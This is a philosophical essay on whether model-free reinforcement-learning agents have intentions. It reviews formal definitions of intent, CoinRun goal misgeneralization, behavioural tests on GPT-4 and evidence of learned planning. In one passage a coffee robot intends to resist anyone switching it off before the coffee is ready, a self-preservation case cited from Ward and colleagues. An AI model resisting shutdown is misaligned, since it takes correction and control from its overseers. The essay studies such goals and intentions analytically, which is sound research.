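If a deployed robot's program no longer computes prediction errors, an observer has to calculate them. Ashton and Franklin accept that identifying a model-free agent's intent takes outside analysis, but they don't think this means the intent is absent. However, outside calculations can vary greatly in how much they are about the robot itself.

The calculation is best justified when the robot chooses by action values. A deployed Q-learning robot still stores its estimate of 0.9 for pressing the button, and it presses the button because of that estimate. The observer only works out what follows from numbers that already affect the robot's behavior, so it seems reasonable to let the calculation stand in for a reaction the robot would have had during training.

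If the engineer has deleted the actor's critic, the observer has to use a saved copy. Suppose the engineer also kept a second critic, trained to predict how much dust the same robot would pick up on its way to the coffee. This critic predicts well, and by its estimates the robot is disappointed by a clean floor. The robot contains neither critic, so swapping one for the other changes the test's answer but not the robot's behaviour. The first critic trained the actor, which may be a reason to prefer it, but that reason comes from the robot's history, and nothing in the robot's present state favours either critic.

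The observer has even more freedom when a policy was trained without a critic, because calculating a value function for it requires choosing a reward function first. With a reward of 1 for coffee, a missing coffee produces an error of −1. With a reward of 1 for the sound of the buzzer and nothing for coffee, the closed door is worth 1 and the open door 0, so a silent buzzer produces an error of −1 and a missing coffee produces none. Both calculations are correct. The observer can rule out the second by using only the reward function from training, but the observer is then assuming that the robot wants what its training rewarded. The CoinRun agent is a reason to doubt that assumption. Calculated from its training reward, a missing coin would have been a disappointment, yet the agent generally ran straight past the coin.

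## Do tests based on the agent's choices do better?

An observer could ignore the CoinRun agent's value estimates, give it the coin, and see whether it keeps running. Under this approach, an outcome is an aim if the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been impossible or certain to happen anyway. For example, Nora fills the kettle because she wants tea. She wouldn't fill it if there were no tea in the house, or if someone had just handed her a cup of tea.

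These tests give sensible results for the coffee robot. It still presses the button when the buzzer is disconnected, so the sound was not its aim. If the door is already open, it doesn't press, which suggests it had been pressing to open the door. Neither result depends on how a critic happened to divide its estimate between the door and the sound.

### Ashton's definition of direct intent

Ashton defines direct intent, the strictest kind in criminal law, by four conditions. An agent directly intends a result of its action if it meets all of them:

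- Free agency: the agent could have done something else.
- Knowledge: the agent can observe the result or infer it.
- Foreseeable causality: by the agent's own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- Aim: the agent aims at the result.

Under the knowledge condition, the coffee robot can't intend to wake someone asleep behind the door, because it can't tell from what it perceives whether anyone is there. But most of the difficulty is in the last condition, which Ashton revised.

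In Ashton's 2021 preprint, it was enough for the agent to have an "implicit aim", which means it had another option that it thought was less likely to cause the result. He argues that courts already reason this way. If someone of sound mind picks up a gun she knows is loaded, points it at another person's head and fires, courts infer that she aimed to harm him. The condition also excuses people who have no better option. If a child in a burning tower will die whether a parent throws it out or leaves it in the smoke, the parent has no less deadly option and so doesn't intend the death.

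The gun example is convincing because people rarely fire at someone's head for any other reason. When an action has several effects, the fact that a safer alternative existed doesn't show which effect the agent wanted. That is why the condition was wrong about the dentist's patient.

The 2022 journal version drops the implicit aim and offers a counterfactual one for algorithms that don't assign a number to every state. A result of an action is an aim if the agent would choose a different action in a world where this one could not produce that result. The patient's aim is to cure his toothache, since he would stay at home if the extraction couldn't do that. He would still have the tooth out if the extraction couldn't hurt, so the pain is not an aim.

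This wording works only if the agent would have a reason to switch. If the coffee machine is gone, the coffee robot's return is 0 whether it presses or waits, so it might press anyway. If there is a penalty of even 0.01 for pressing, pressing is worth −0.01 and waiting is worth 0, so a robot that knows the machine is gone will wait.

### Several reasons for one action

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a harder case. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Each death would be worth 50 to him. Louis would still plant the bomb if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so a test that considers one death at a time implies that he aimed at neither.

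Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by considering sets of outcomes and supposing that they happen anyway, instead of being impossible. They start from a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Fixing a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each complete outcome.

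If we fix Rufus's death, doing nothing is worth 50 to Louis and planting the bomb is worth 100, so he still plants it. If we fix both deaths, doing nothing is worth 100 as well, and he no longer has a reason to act. In general, an agent intends to affect a set of variables by doing a if the set belongs to some larger or equal set O for which

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with the variables in O fixed as a would leave them,

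where a′ is one of the alternatives under comparison, and no smaller part of O would be enough. If Louis cared only about Rufus, fixing Rufus's death would be enough by itself, so Sibella's death would be a side effect.

So far the definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to have. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that, of all the values the agent thinks its action might produce, it intends the one with the highest expected utility.

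The result can depend on which alternatives the observer considers. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs 1. If the only alternative considered is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If it is the other job, which pays the same, he intends only to impress her. A similar problem arises if the coffee robot has two buttons that open the door equally well. If the only alternative to pressing the left button is pressing the right one, the robot intends nothing by pressing the left, because the alternative is already just as good.

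The choice of variables matters even more. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a loop of track, where it hits one man, whose body stops it. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person counts as intending his death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is the same problem as that of the terror bomber who needs people only to seem dead, and the definition leaves it to whoever builds the model.

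Their last hard case is a student who studies for an exam. Good grades are worth 10 to her, the job they lead to is worth another 10, and studying costs 1. She wouldn't study if she were guaranteed the grades, because the job would follow, but she would still study for the grades if she were guaranteed only the job. The smallest set that removes her reason to study therefore contains only the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job.

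The same thing happens with a coffee robot that earns an extra 0.5 whenever the door opens. Pressing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If the coffee were going to come anyway, waiting would be worth 0.9, so the robot would still press. If the door were going to open anyway, the coffee would follow and waiting would be worth 1.4, as much as pressing. On this definition, the robot intends to open the door but not to get coffee, even though coffee earns it twice as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the student's case by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, separate from the grades. A separate variable for the robot's bonus would likewise make the coffee count as intended, even though adding it changes only the observer's description of the robot.

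### The garage fire

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the fullest treatment of the approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They build on the 2018 definition but find two faults in its second step. Under that step, an agent can intend an outcome it has no influence over, or fail to intend the outcome it acted for.

Their example is a program that recommends videos and wants the user to watch. It can match the user's taste or show something addictive. Now and then the user falls asleep with the app running, which scores even better than watching, although the program can't make it happen. Since sleep is the best possible outcome, the 2018 definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep and doesn't intend the watching it actually brings about.

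Ward and colleagues represent a decision with a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for things that depend on chance or on other variables, and diamonds for the agent's utility. An arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. With an equation for each variable except the decision, and probabilities for the outside factors, one can calculate the expected utility of any policy.

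In the diagram for their first example, Bob decides whether to set fire to his garage. One arrow goes from his decision to the insurance payment, and another from the payment to his utility. A third goes from the fire to his neighbour Alice's car, which burns, but no arrow leads from the car to anything else. Bob intends to collect the insurance money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car, although he knows that he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

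The formal definition adds one refinement, which another example explains. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't get through, and a submarine wanders into the minefield by chance. The spy is pleased, but didn't cause this and so didn't intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore fix an outcome only in some settings, where a setting is one complete way for the outside factors to turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there are a set of variables Y, which includes the outcome, and a collection of settings W for each variable, which includes the given one, such that

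expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed, in the settings W, at the values π would give it.

Here π̂ is another policy the agent could have followed. As before, Y must be as small as possible, and so must each W. The collections of settings replace the old second step, because they pick out particular outcomes and not just variables.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome, at least in the agent's own model of the world. A program that knows it can't send users to sleep therefore can't intend to. They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. In the coffee robot's diagram, arrows lead from pressing to the door, then to the coffee, then to the robot's utility. An arrow leads into the buzzer but none leads out, so the robot can't intend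 the sound. This holds even if one fuse supplies both the buzzer and the coffee machine, the case in which the disappointment test gave the wrong answer.

The test also works for long shots. Suppose a marksman has a 1% chance of hitting his target, a hit is worth 1, and shooting subtracts 0.001. Shooting is then worth 0.009. If the target were going to fall anyway in exactly those settings where his shot would have hit it, not shooting would be worth 0.01. He would choose not to shoot, so by this test he intends to hit the target. An observer doesn't have to decide whether a disappointment of 0.01 is large enough to count.

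The definition counts means as intended, as the law does. Ward and colleagues use their own example of a coffee robot, which must get beans, work an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot intends each of these steps, since it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. The definition deliberately leaves out side effects that the agent is certain of but doesn't want, such as destroying Alice's car, although English law can count these as intended. The definition still requires Y to be as small as possible, so the student still doesn't intend to get a job.

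### Experiments on a game-playing agent and a language model

Applying the definition requires knowing an agent's utility and its model of the world, and researchers usually know neither. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, behavioural definition. An agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy if that outcome were going to happen anyway. As in the first definition, the set of outcomes must be the smallest possible. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment and departs from its current policy only to gain something.

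Ward and colleagues apply this to published results on CoinRun. The original agent, which had always found the coin at the end of the level, didn't change course when researchers put a coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

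These conclusions fit what else is known about the agents, but the test is less strict than the definition. The definition requires that the agent get the coin whatever it does, while putting a coin in its path only makes the coin easy to get. Guaranteeing the coin would be hard in CoinRun, because reaching it ends the episode and leaves no behaviour to observe. Ward and colleagues also point out that they can't check every combination of outcomes, so they have shown only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to act as it did.

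Ward and colleagues then test GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guarantees an outcome. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 tells him to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic. They take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help.

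In another test, GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". It answers a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. If the user has already mentioned a banana, it just agrees that a banana is a good choice, but if the user has mentioned an apple, it keeps hinting. When the instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first hints at monkeys, then moves on to bananas once the user has said "monkey". By the behavioural definition, it intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

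The last test gives the wrong result in one case. A user asks GPT-4 to translate French text that contains instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user adds "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refuses. Its behaviour changed when the outcome, the user knowing how to make C-4, was already in place, so by the definition GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

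Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, in which case it taught the user unintentionally. Or it may have known from the start, and the word "C-4" may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the translation may have been intentional. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. One could check this by adding a sentence that names C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would explain the refusal, and the original test would not be evidence of what GPT-4 had intended.

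The other GPT-4 results need the same kind of check, and the tests should also be repeated. Ward and colleagues present single exchanges without reporting how often each response occurs, and they acknowledge that small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. The results are more useful as illustrations of the test than as evidence of what GPT-4 intends.

### Attributing desires to an opaque agent

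An observer who can't change an agent's environment may still be able to record what the agent does. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no access to the agent's program or reward function. The observer sorts the recorded situations into a limited number of states, then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and how often each state follows. The result is a policy graph, a network of states joined by probabilities.

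The observer then guesses at the agent's desires. In this method, a desire is a type of state together with an action that would fulfil the desire, such as standing at the serving counter with soup and handing it over. The observer uses the graph to calculate the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from its current state. If that probability is above a chosen threshold, the observer attributes an intention to the agent.

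Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup. They guessed three desires: to start a soup, to add an onion to one, and to serve it. With a threshold of 0.5, their best result came from an agent that had an attributed intention 77% of the time in one kitchen and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. In a different kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. Gaps between attributed intentions can be informative, as when one agent went 80 steps without one because it was waiting for a plate that its partner hadn't passed.

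High certainty alone is weak evidence of an aim, because an agent that moved at random also scored well on it, though only in rare states where almost any sequence of moves would succeed. More seriously, a policy graph can't distinguish aims from side effects. From the closed door, the coffee robot is certain both to sound the buzzer and to reach the coffee, so an observer would have as much evidence that it wants the sound as that it wants the coffee. To tell which it wants, the observer would need to know what the robot does when the buzzer is disconnected, and a record of ordinary mornings doesn't contain that. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that such questions require a causal model and not just statistics.

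In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose five measures that don't require guessing the agent's goals. They measure how an agent's actions relate to its surroundings and its past, including how well its earlier actions predict the next one and how often it acts against distracting cues. The authors expect model-free agents to score lower than model-based agents on four of the five, but have not yet tested this. Even if they are right, the measures would show only how intentional an action is, not what the agent intended by it. Reliable agents also seem to score lower on one measure, which rises as the agent's action becomes harder to predict from its surroundings. A robot that always presses at the closed door scores 0 on it, whether it presses out of habit or because it has worked out that pressing leads to the coffee.

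### When the agent can't respond

A choice test can reveal an agent's aim only if the agent can respond to the observer's changes. We can compare a robot that has a fixed policy with one that plans and knows about each change, assuming that each press reduces the reward by 0.01.

| Change | Fixed policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone disconnects the buzzer | Presses | Presses |
| The door is already open | Walks through | Walks through |
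| Coffee will come whether or not the robot presses | Presses | Waits |
| Someone has removed the coffee machine | Presses | Waits |

Both robots pass the open-door test, which looked like good evidence of an aim. The robot with the fixed policy walks through because it learned one response to a closed door and another to an open one. Ward and colleagues model the decision of this kind of agent as the choice of a whole policy, and this robot's policy is the same in every row. By their behavioural definition, it therefore intends nothing, not even to open the door. If the observer treats each press as a separate decision, the same robot intends to open the door but not to get coffee.

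Retraining the robot after each change would let it adapt, but the experiment would then test the training process, which responds to the reward function. If coffee always came anyway, training would soon stop the pressing. That would confirm that training favours coffee without showing what the deployed robot wants. GPT-4 is a better subject in this respect because it can change its behaviour in response to a prompt without retraining.

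### Does the definition still need a utility?

The first definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* compares expected utilities. If we use the reward function as the utility, which is the obvious choice for a trained agent, the definition gives the wrong answer for the first CoinRun agent. That agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so if it were going to get the coin anyway, running to the end of the level would gain it nothing. The definition would then imply that it ran there in order to get the coin, when in fact it ran past coins.

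The behavioural definition avoids this mistake because the observer doesn't have to specify a utility. It relies instead on the agent's being good at getting whatever it wants. Ward and colleagues need that assumption to prove that their two definitions agree, and they say that it is unclear how far it holds for language models. Without it, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors. (Even with it, many reward functions can favour one policy.)

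In an extreme case, imagine a robot for which coffee is worth −1 and which always takes the action with the lowest value. Pressing is worth −0.9 and waiting −0.81, so it presses. It would act the same as an ordinary coffee robot after any change an observer could make, so no choice test could distinguish a robot that seeks coffee from one that hates coffee and always chooses the action it values least. Preferring the simpler explanation helps little, since the two programs differ by only a couple of minus signs.

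A follower of Dennett would deny that these are different desires. If desires are whatever best predicts behaviour, the second robot wants coffee too, and its engineer has merely written costs where others write rewards. This seems right about the extreme case, but smaller errors are harder to dismiss. The CoinRun agent might want to reach the end of the level, or it might want the coin but recognise one only when it is next to a wall. Both descriptions fit an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level. If the first is correct, an engineer would have to change what the agent wants, but if the second is correct, the engineer would only have to improve its ability to recognise coins.

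## Can learned values amount to intentions without planning?

A robot with a fixed policy presses its button whether or not the press will bring coffee, so a test based on its choices suggests that it intends nothing by pressing. Ashton and Franklin would disagree, because they hold that an agent can intend an outcome without a model of the environment. In their view, its training can take the place of the foresight a person would have.

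### Duff's three conditions

The argument uses Duff's definition of intention, under which an agent must desire an outcome, believe that its action might cause it, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't include a plan.

Ashton and Franklin look for a counterpart to each condition in a model-free agent. For wanting, they point to the reward function, since one could plausibly say that an agent desires an outcome if it receives more reward for that outcome than for others. For belief, they point to training. If pressing led to coffee more often than waiting did, training made pressing more probable. For the third condition, which concerns why the agent acts, they point to the policy. The deployed agent presses because its policy favours pressing as a result of that experience.

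The first match can fail, as it did for the CoinRun agent, which ran past its only source of reward. Ashton and Franklin themselves doubt that such training amounts to a belief. They also mention a simpler definition, from Quillien and German's research on how ordinary people use the word. By this definition, an agent intended an outcome if its attitude towards that outcome caused it to happen. The definition requires no belief, but it does require an attitude towards the coffee, and a robot that stores the number 0.9 for pressing has at most an attitude towards pressing.

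### Habit and fast thinking

People also do many things without thinking about where they will lead. Some psychologists divide thought into fast, automatic processes (System 1) and slow, effortful reasoning (System 2). Ashton and Franklin compare a deployed model-free agent to System 1. They draw on Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a person recognizes a familiar situation and recalls a response that worked before. They warn that psychologists dispute the two-system theory, and that resembling it gives a program no scientific support.

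The comparison matters because habits can apparently be intentional. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a cook adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He may do it while thinking about something else, but he could say why if asked. Ashton and Franklin rely here on Schlosser, who argues in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action* that most everyday behaviour can be intentional even if most of it is automatic.

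Schlosser thinks we call the cook's action intentional partly because we assume that the cook has added spice many times before, at least sometimes with a conscious intention. On his account, an automatic action is intentional only if it comes from a habit that the person formed by acting with conscious intent, or consciously endorsed later. The person must also still endorse the intention and still be able to bring it to mind.

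Without that history, he thinks an action can have a goal and still not be intentional. One of his cases is a person who has absorbed a stereotype from her surroundings. When she meets a member of the stereotyped group, the stereotype triggers the goal of being rude, and she pursues that goal without noticing it. She adjusts her rudeness to the situation, so her behaviour is more than a reflex. Schlosser calls it "goal-directed, but not intentional". (He acknowledges that other researchers have failed to replicate some of the experiments behind such cases.)

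A robot that learned to press a button by trial and error never had a conscious intention to get coffee, so it fails Schlosser's test. His account supports Ashton and Franklin's claim that intentional action doesn't require planning each time, but not their claim that an agent could do without conscious intention altogether.

The account doesn't rule out machines in principle, because it requires consciousness only in a functional sense, in which information is conscious if it is available for reasoning, decisions and speech. An engineer could build a robot that first plans its way to the coffee and then trains a fast policy to copy its plans. Once the policy is good enough, the robot presses without planning, much as the cook adds spice. If the robot can still consult its model, it has a rough counterpart of the cook's history and of his ability to say what he is doing. If the engineer deletes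 the model, the robot still has that history but can no longer say what it is doing.

### Belief and the training environment

Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when we consider it together with the environment in which it learned. They compare such an agent to a person in an example from Simon who has learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. She can't explain her solution unless she has the puzzle, or a mental model of it, in front of her. Likewise, a policy makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know what the agent's actions led to in training.

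We can learn from the training environment what a robot's values were originally about, but it is less clear that the environment can give the robot a belief. Suppose two robots learn in different buildings. In the first, the button opens a door to the coffee, and in the second, it calls a trolley that brings the coffee. Both robots end up with a value of 0.9 for pressing and 0.81 for waiting, and both use the same rule to choose. If the training environment supplies the belief, the first robot presses in order to open a door and the second in order to call a trolley, even though their programs do exactly the same thing when they press.

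A defender can reply that history often determines what something represents. A photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her and not of her sister, even if nobody can tell by looking. Similarly, the first robot's 0.9 might be about the door because experience with the door produced it. This is a reasonable account of what the number is about, if it is about anything. But Duff's third condition requires that the agent act because of its belief, and the difference between door and trolley has no effect on what either robot does at the button.

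Ashton and Franklin accept that, in practice, an agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions can't easily obey a rule such as "do not lie", since lying depends on the effect one intends. Engineers sometimes add a shield, a program that blocks actions that would break a rule. The shield often has a model of the environment, so it could stop the coffee robot from pressing when the buzzer would wake someone. Ashton and Franklin suggest that one could regard the shield as a second cognitive system within the agent. The combined machine would then foresee some consequences, but it would use that foresight to prevent actions and not to choose the coffee.

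### Which outcome made the value high?

In their 2020 paper on explaining what agents do, *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield argue that one can't in general work out from an agent's values after training which outcomes it expects. A value of 0.9 could come from coffee, tea or anything else that earns the same reward after the same delay.

They give an example without discounting in which an agent moves twice, each time up or down. It earns 2 for moving in the same direction both times and 1 for changing direction. The best route after either first move earns 2, so both first moves have a value of 2. Someone who knows only that the starting state has a value of 2 can't tell which route the agent will take.

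The example depends on a tie, so perhaps the agent doesn't expect one route more than the other. An observer with the full table and a map of the environment could also trace the best routes. The result is therefore a limit on what the values reveal by themselves. It still affects the belief condition, because a model-free robot has no such map.

Yau and colleagues' solution is to collect the missing information during training. Alongside its action values, the agent learns what they call a belief map, which predicts how often each later step will occur, discounted for delay. Let H(s, a) be the list of predictions for taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent applies the update

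H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)],

where 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the step just taken and 0 for every other step, and a′ is the action with the highest value in the new state. This is the Q-learning rule with a count of steps in place of the reward.

For the coffee robot, with the same learning rate of 0.5 as before, the belief map for pressing the button develops as follows.

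| After | Predicted presses | Predicted walks to the coffee | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Long training | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The value is the sum of each prediction multiplied by the reward for that step. At the end of training, this is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the whole value comes from the walk to the coffee. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the values agree in this way throughout training if both are tables that start at 0. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start with random weights, but the method also worked well in their experiments with networks.

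The belief map can reveal mistakes that would otherwise be hard to see. In one experiment, an agent learned blackjack, a card game in which a player who goes over 21 loses, from a small, fixed set of stored experience. Its belief map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated how often it would lose by going over 21. A simulation of the actual game would have shown the likely outcomes, but not what the agent had learned to expect.

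Even so, the term "belief map" is an overstatement. The agent chooses by its action values and would act the same if the map were deleted. The map also records everything the agent expects to happen on the way, including side effects. If the coffee robot's map had an entry for the buzzer, it would be as high as the entry for the open door.

### Making the coffee bad

Psychologists use an experiment to test whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. In a classic version from the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that caused nausea, to make the pellets unpleasant to them. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets.

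This procedure, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, must withhold the pellets during the test. If pressing still produced them, a rat could learn from the new experience that pressing was a bad idea. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. Rats with moderate training did press less. In later experiments, Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing, which psychologists take as a sign of habit.

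One could try the same with the coffee robot. An engineer starts it somewhere else, gives it coffee with a reward of −1, and lets it learn from this. She then returns it to the closed door and turns off its learning.

| What the robot stores | Value of pressing at the closed door | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Action values only | 0.9 | Presses |
| A model of each step, and rewards | −0.9 | Waits |
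| A belief map, and rewards | −0.9 | Waits |

The first robot has nothing connecting the button to the coffee, so bad experiences with coffee elsewhere don't change the 0.9. The second works out that the button opens the door, that the door leads to the coffee, and that the coffee is now worth −1.

Unlike the agents that Yau and colleagues studied, the third robot uses its belief map to choose. It multiplies its stored prediction of coffee, 0.9, by the new reward of −1. Yau and colleagues note that their map resembles the successor representation, an earlier method that stores predictions of future states to help an agent learn in changing environments. A robot of this kind passes the devaluation test without planning, because it never works through a sequence of steps.

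This seems to be the best case for intention without planning. The robot stores a prediction that pressing will lead to coffee, stores separately how good coffee is, and presses because of both. If we accept these as a belief and a desire, the robot meets all three of Duff's conditions. But the prediction is crude. Suppose there is a lobby between the door and the coffee. One day the robot starts in the lobby and finds that the lobby now leads to a broom cupboard. It corrects its prediction for the lobby, but its prediction for pressing the button still includes coffee. A planner would infer from the change in the lobby that pressing no longer leads to coffee, and would stop pressing.

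The experiment needs a control if the robot uses a neural network. Learning that coffee is bad changes the network's weights, which may also affect its value estimate for the button, perhaps only because the two scenes look alike. The engineer could add a second button that leads to tea. A robot that knows what each button does should stop pressing the coffee button and keep pressing the tea button.

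Failing the test is good evidence that a robot doesn't press because it expects coffee, but it would not show that every habit is unintentional. A cook who knows that tonight's guest hates spice may add it anyway out of habit and be annoyed when he notices. Schlosser could say that adding the spice is unintentional tonight, because the cook no longer endorses it, but intentional on other nights. The robot with action values can't notice this kind of slip.

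### Acting for a reason

Butlin's position lies between that of Ashton and Franklin and that of their critics. He thinks reinforcement learning can give a system goals, but in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* he holds that only systems that search ahead with a model can act for reasons. On this view, the coffee robot with action values would have a goal but no reason for pressing the button.

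This division seems sensible, but the robot with the belief map is hard to classify. It doesn't search, yet its prediction of coffee and the current value of coffee together explain why it presses. Someone who takes an umbrella because she expects rain acts for a reason even if she doesn't imagine the afternoon ahead. The robot may also have a reason if a reason is a consideration that the agent represents and responds to, but it doesn't act for one if that requires comparing imagined futures.

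*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, proposing that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what its actions would lead to. On that view, the robot with only action values isn't an agent, so the question of what it intends doesn't arise. The robot with the map may qualify as an agent, depending on how rich the model has to be.

### Commitment

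The belief map doesn't help answer the objection that intentions involve commitment, which Bratman thinks distinguishes them from desires. A robot that compares values afresh at every step never commits to a course of action.

Learned values can look like intentions. Suppose the coffee robot is in the middle of a corridor, with a cup of coffee three steps away in each direction. Both directions have a value of 0.81, so it picks one at random. After one step to the left, the left cup is two steps away and worth 0.9, while the right cup is four steps away and worth about 0.73. The robot keeps going left, as though it had made up its mind. But if someone now replaces the right cup with better coffee worth 1.3, and the robot can see and value the difference, going right is worth 0.95 and the robot turns round. A person who had decided on the left cup might not reconsider for such a small improvement.

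Ashton and Franklin could reply that criminal law doesn't require this kind of commitment. They point out that the law treats provocation, in which someone momentarily and reasonably loses control, as an excuse that reduces guilt without removing it. A person who kills in that state may have planned nothing. This is a good reason not to make long-term plans a condition of intent in law. It doesn't help much with the belief condition, because a provoked killer who stabs someone still knows that stabbing can kill.

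### Automatism

The law also recognises automatism, meaning acts done without awareness, and courts have acquitted people for things they did in their sleep. Ashton and Franklin raise the possibility that model-free agents always act this way, in which case they could never act intentionally. They don't fully answer the objection, but they argue that automatism falls outside the contrast between fast and slow thinking. A driver who brakes without deliberating, for example, is thinking fast but is still awake.

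Like the driver, the robot responds to what it perceives, pressing when the door is closed and walking through when it is open. But a sleepwalker can open a door too, so responding to one's surroundings isn't enough for awareness.

If awareness means conscious experience, the objection has little to do with planning. A chess program that examines millions of positions may experience no more than a robot that looks up a number, and both would then be automata in the legal sense. If awareness means that information is available for reasoning and report, planning matters. Other parts of the planning robot's program can use its prediction of coffee, whereas the robot with action values has no such prediction. In this second sense of awareness, the automatism objection is mostly another form of the objection about belief.

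### Planning in a model-free agent

A model-free agent may learn to plan during training, though the argument so far has assumed that it contains no plans. The label "model-free" only describes how engineers build and train the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports the most detailed evidence of learned planning, from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

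The agent is a neural network with memory that performs three rounds of computation before each move. It has no built-in model of the game. The researchers count the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple formulas for predicting something from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate than similar formulas given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if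 the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

The researchers then tested the plans in levels designed to offer the agent a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route, so they edited the network's activity to represent the long one instead. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

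These edits are closer to changing an intention than the edits to the maze-solving agent, which seemed to change only its belief about where the cheese was. The Sokoban edits leave the boxes and targets where they are and change what the agent will do with them. However, the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step, so the results don't show whether a plan persists on its own, as commitment would require.

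The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is also weaker than the evidence that it forms and follows them. It consists mainly of examples, such as one in which the agent starts with a direct route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. The researchers report signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Ashton and Franklin's critics can't assume that nothing inside the Sokoban agent, at least, predicts what its actions will lead to. The agent also isn't an example of intention without planning, because it seems to plan.

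### Do capable agents need a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design.

Their agent receives a goal as an instruction and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as opening the door, reaching the coffee and returning to the start, or a choice between such sequences. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer who sees only how the agent responds to instructions can estimate P with an error of at most

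√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

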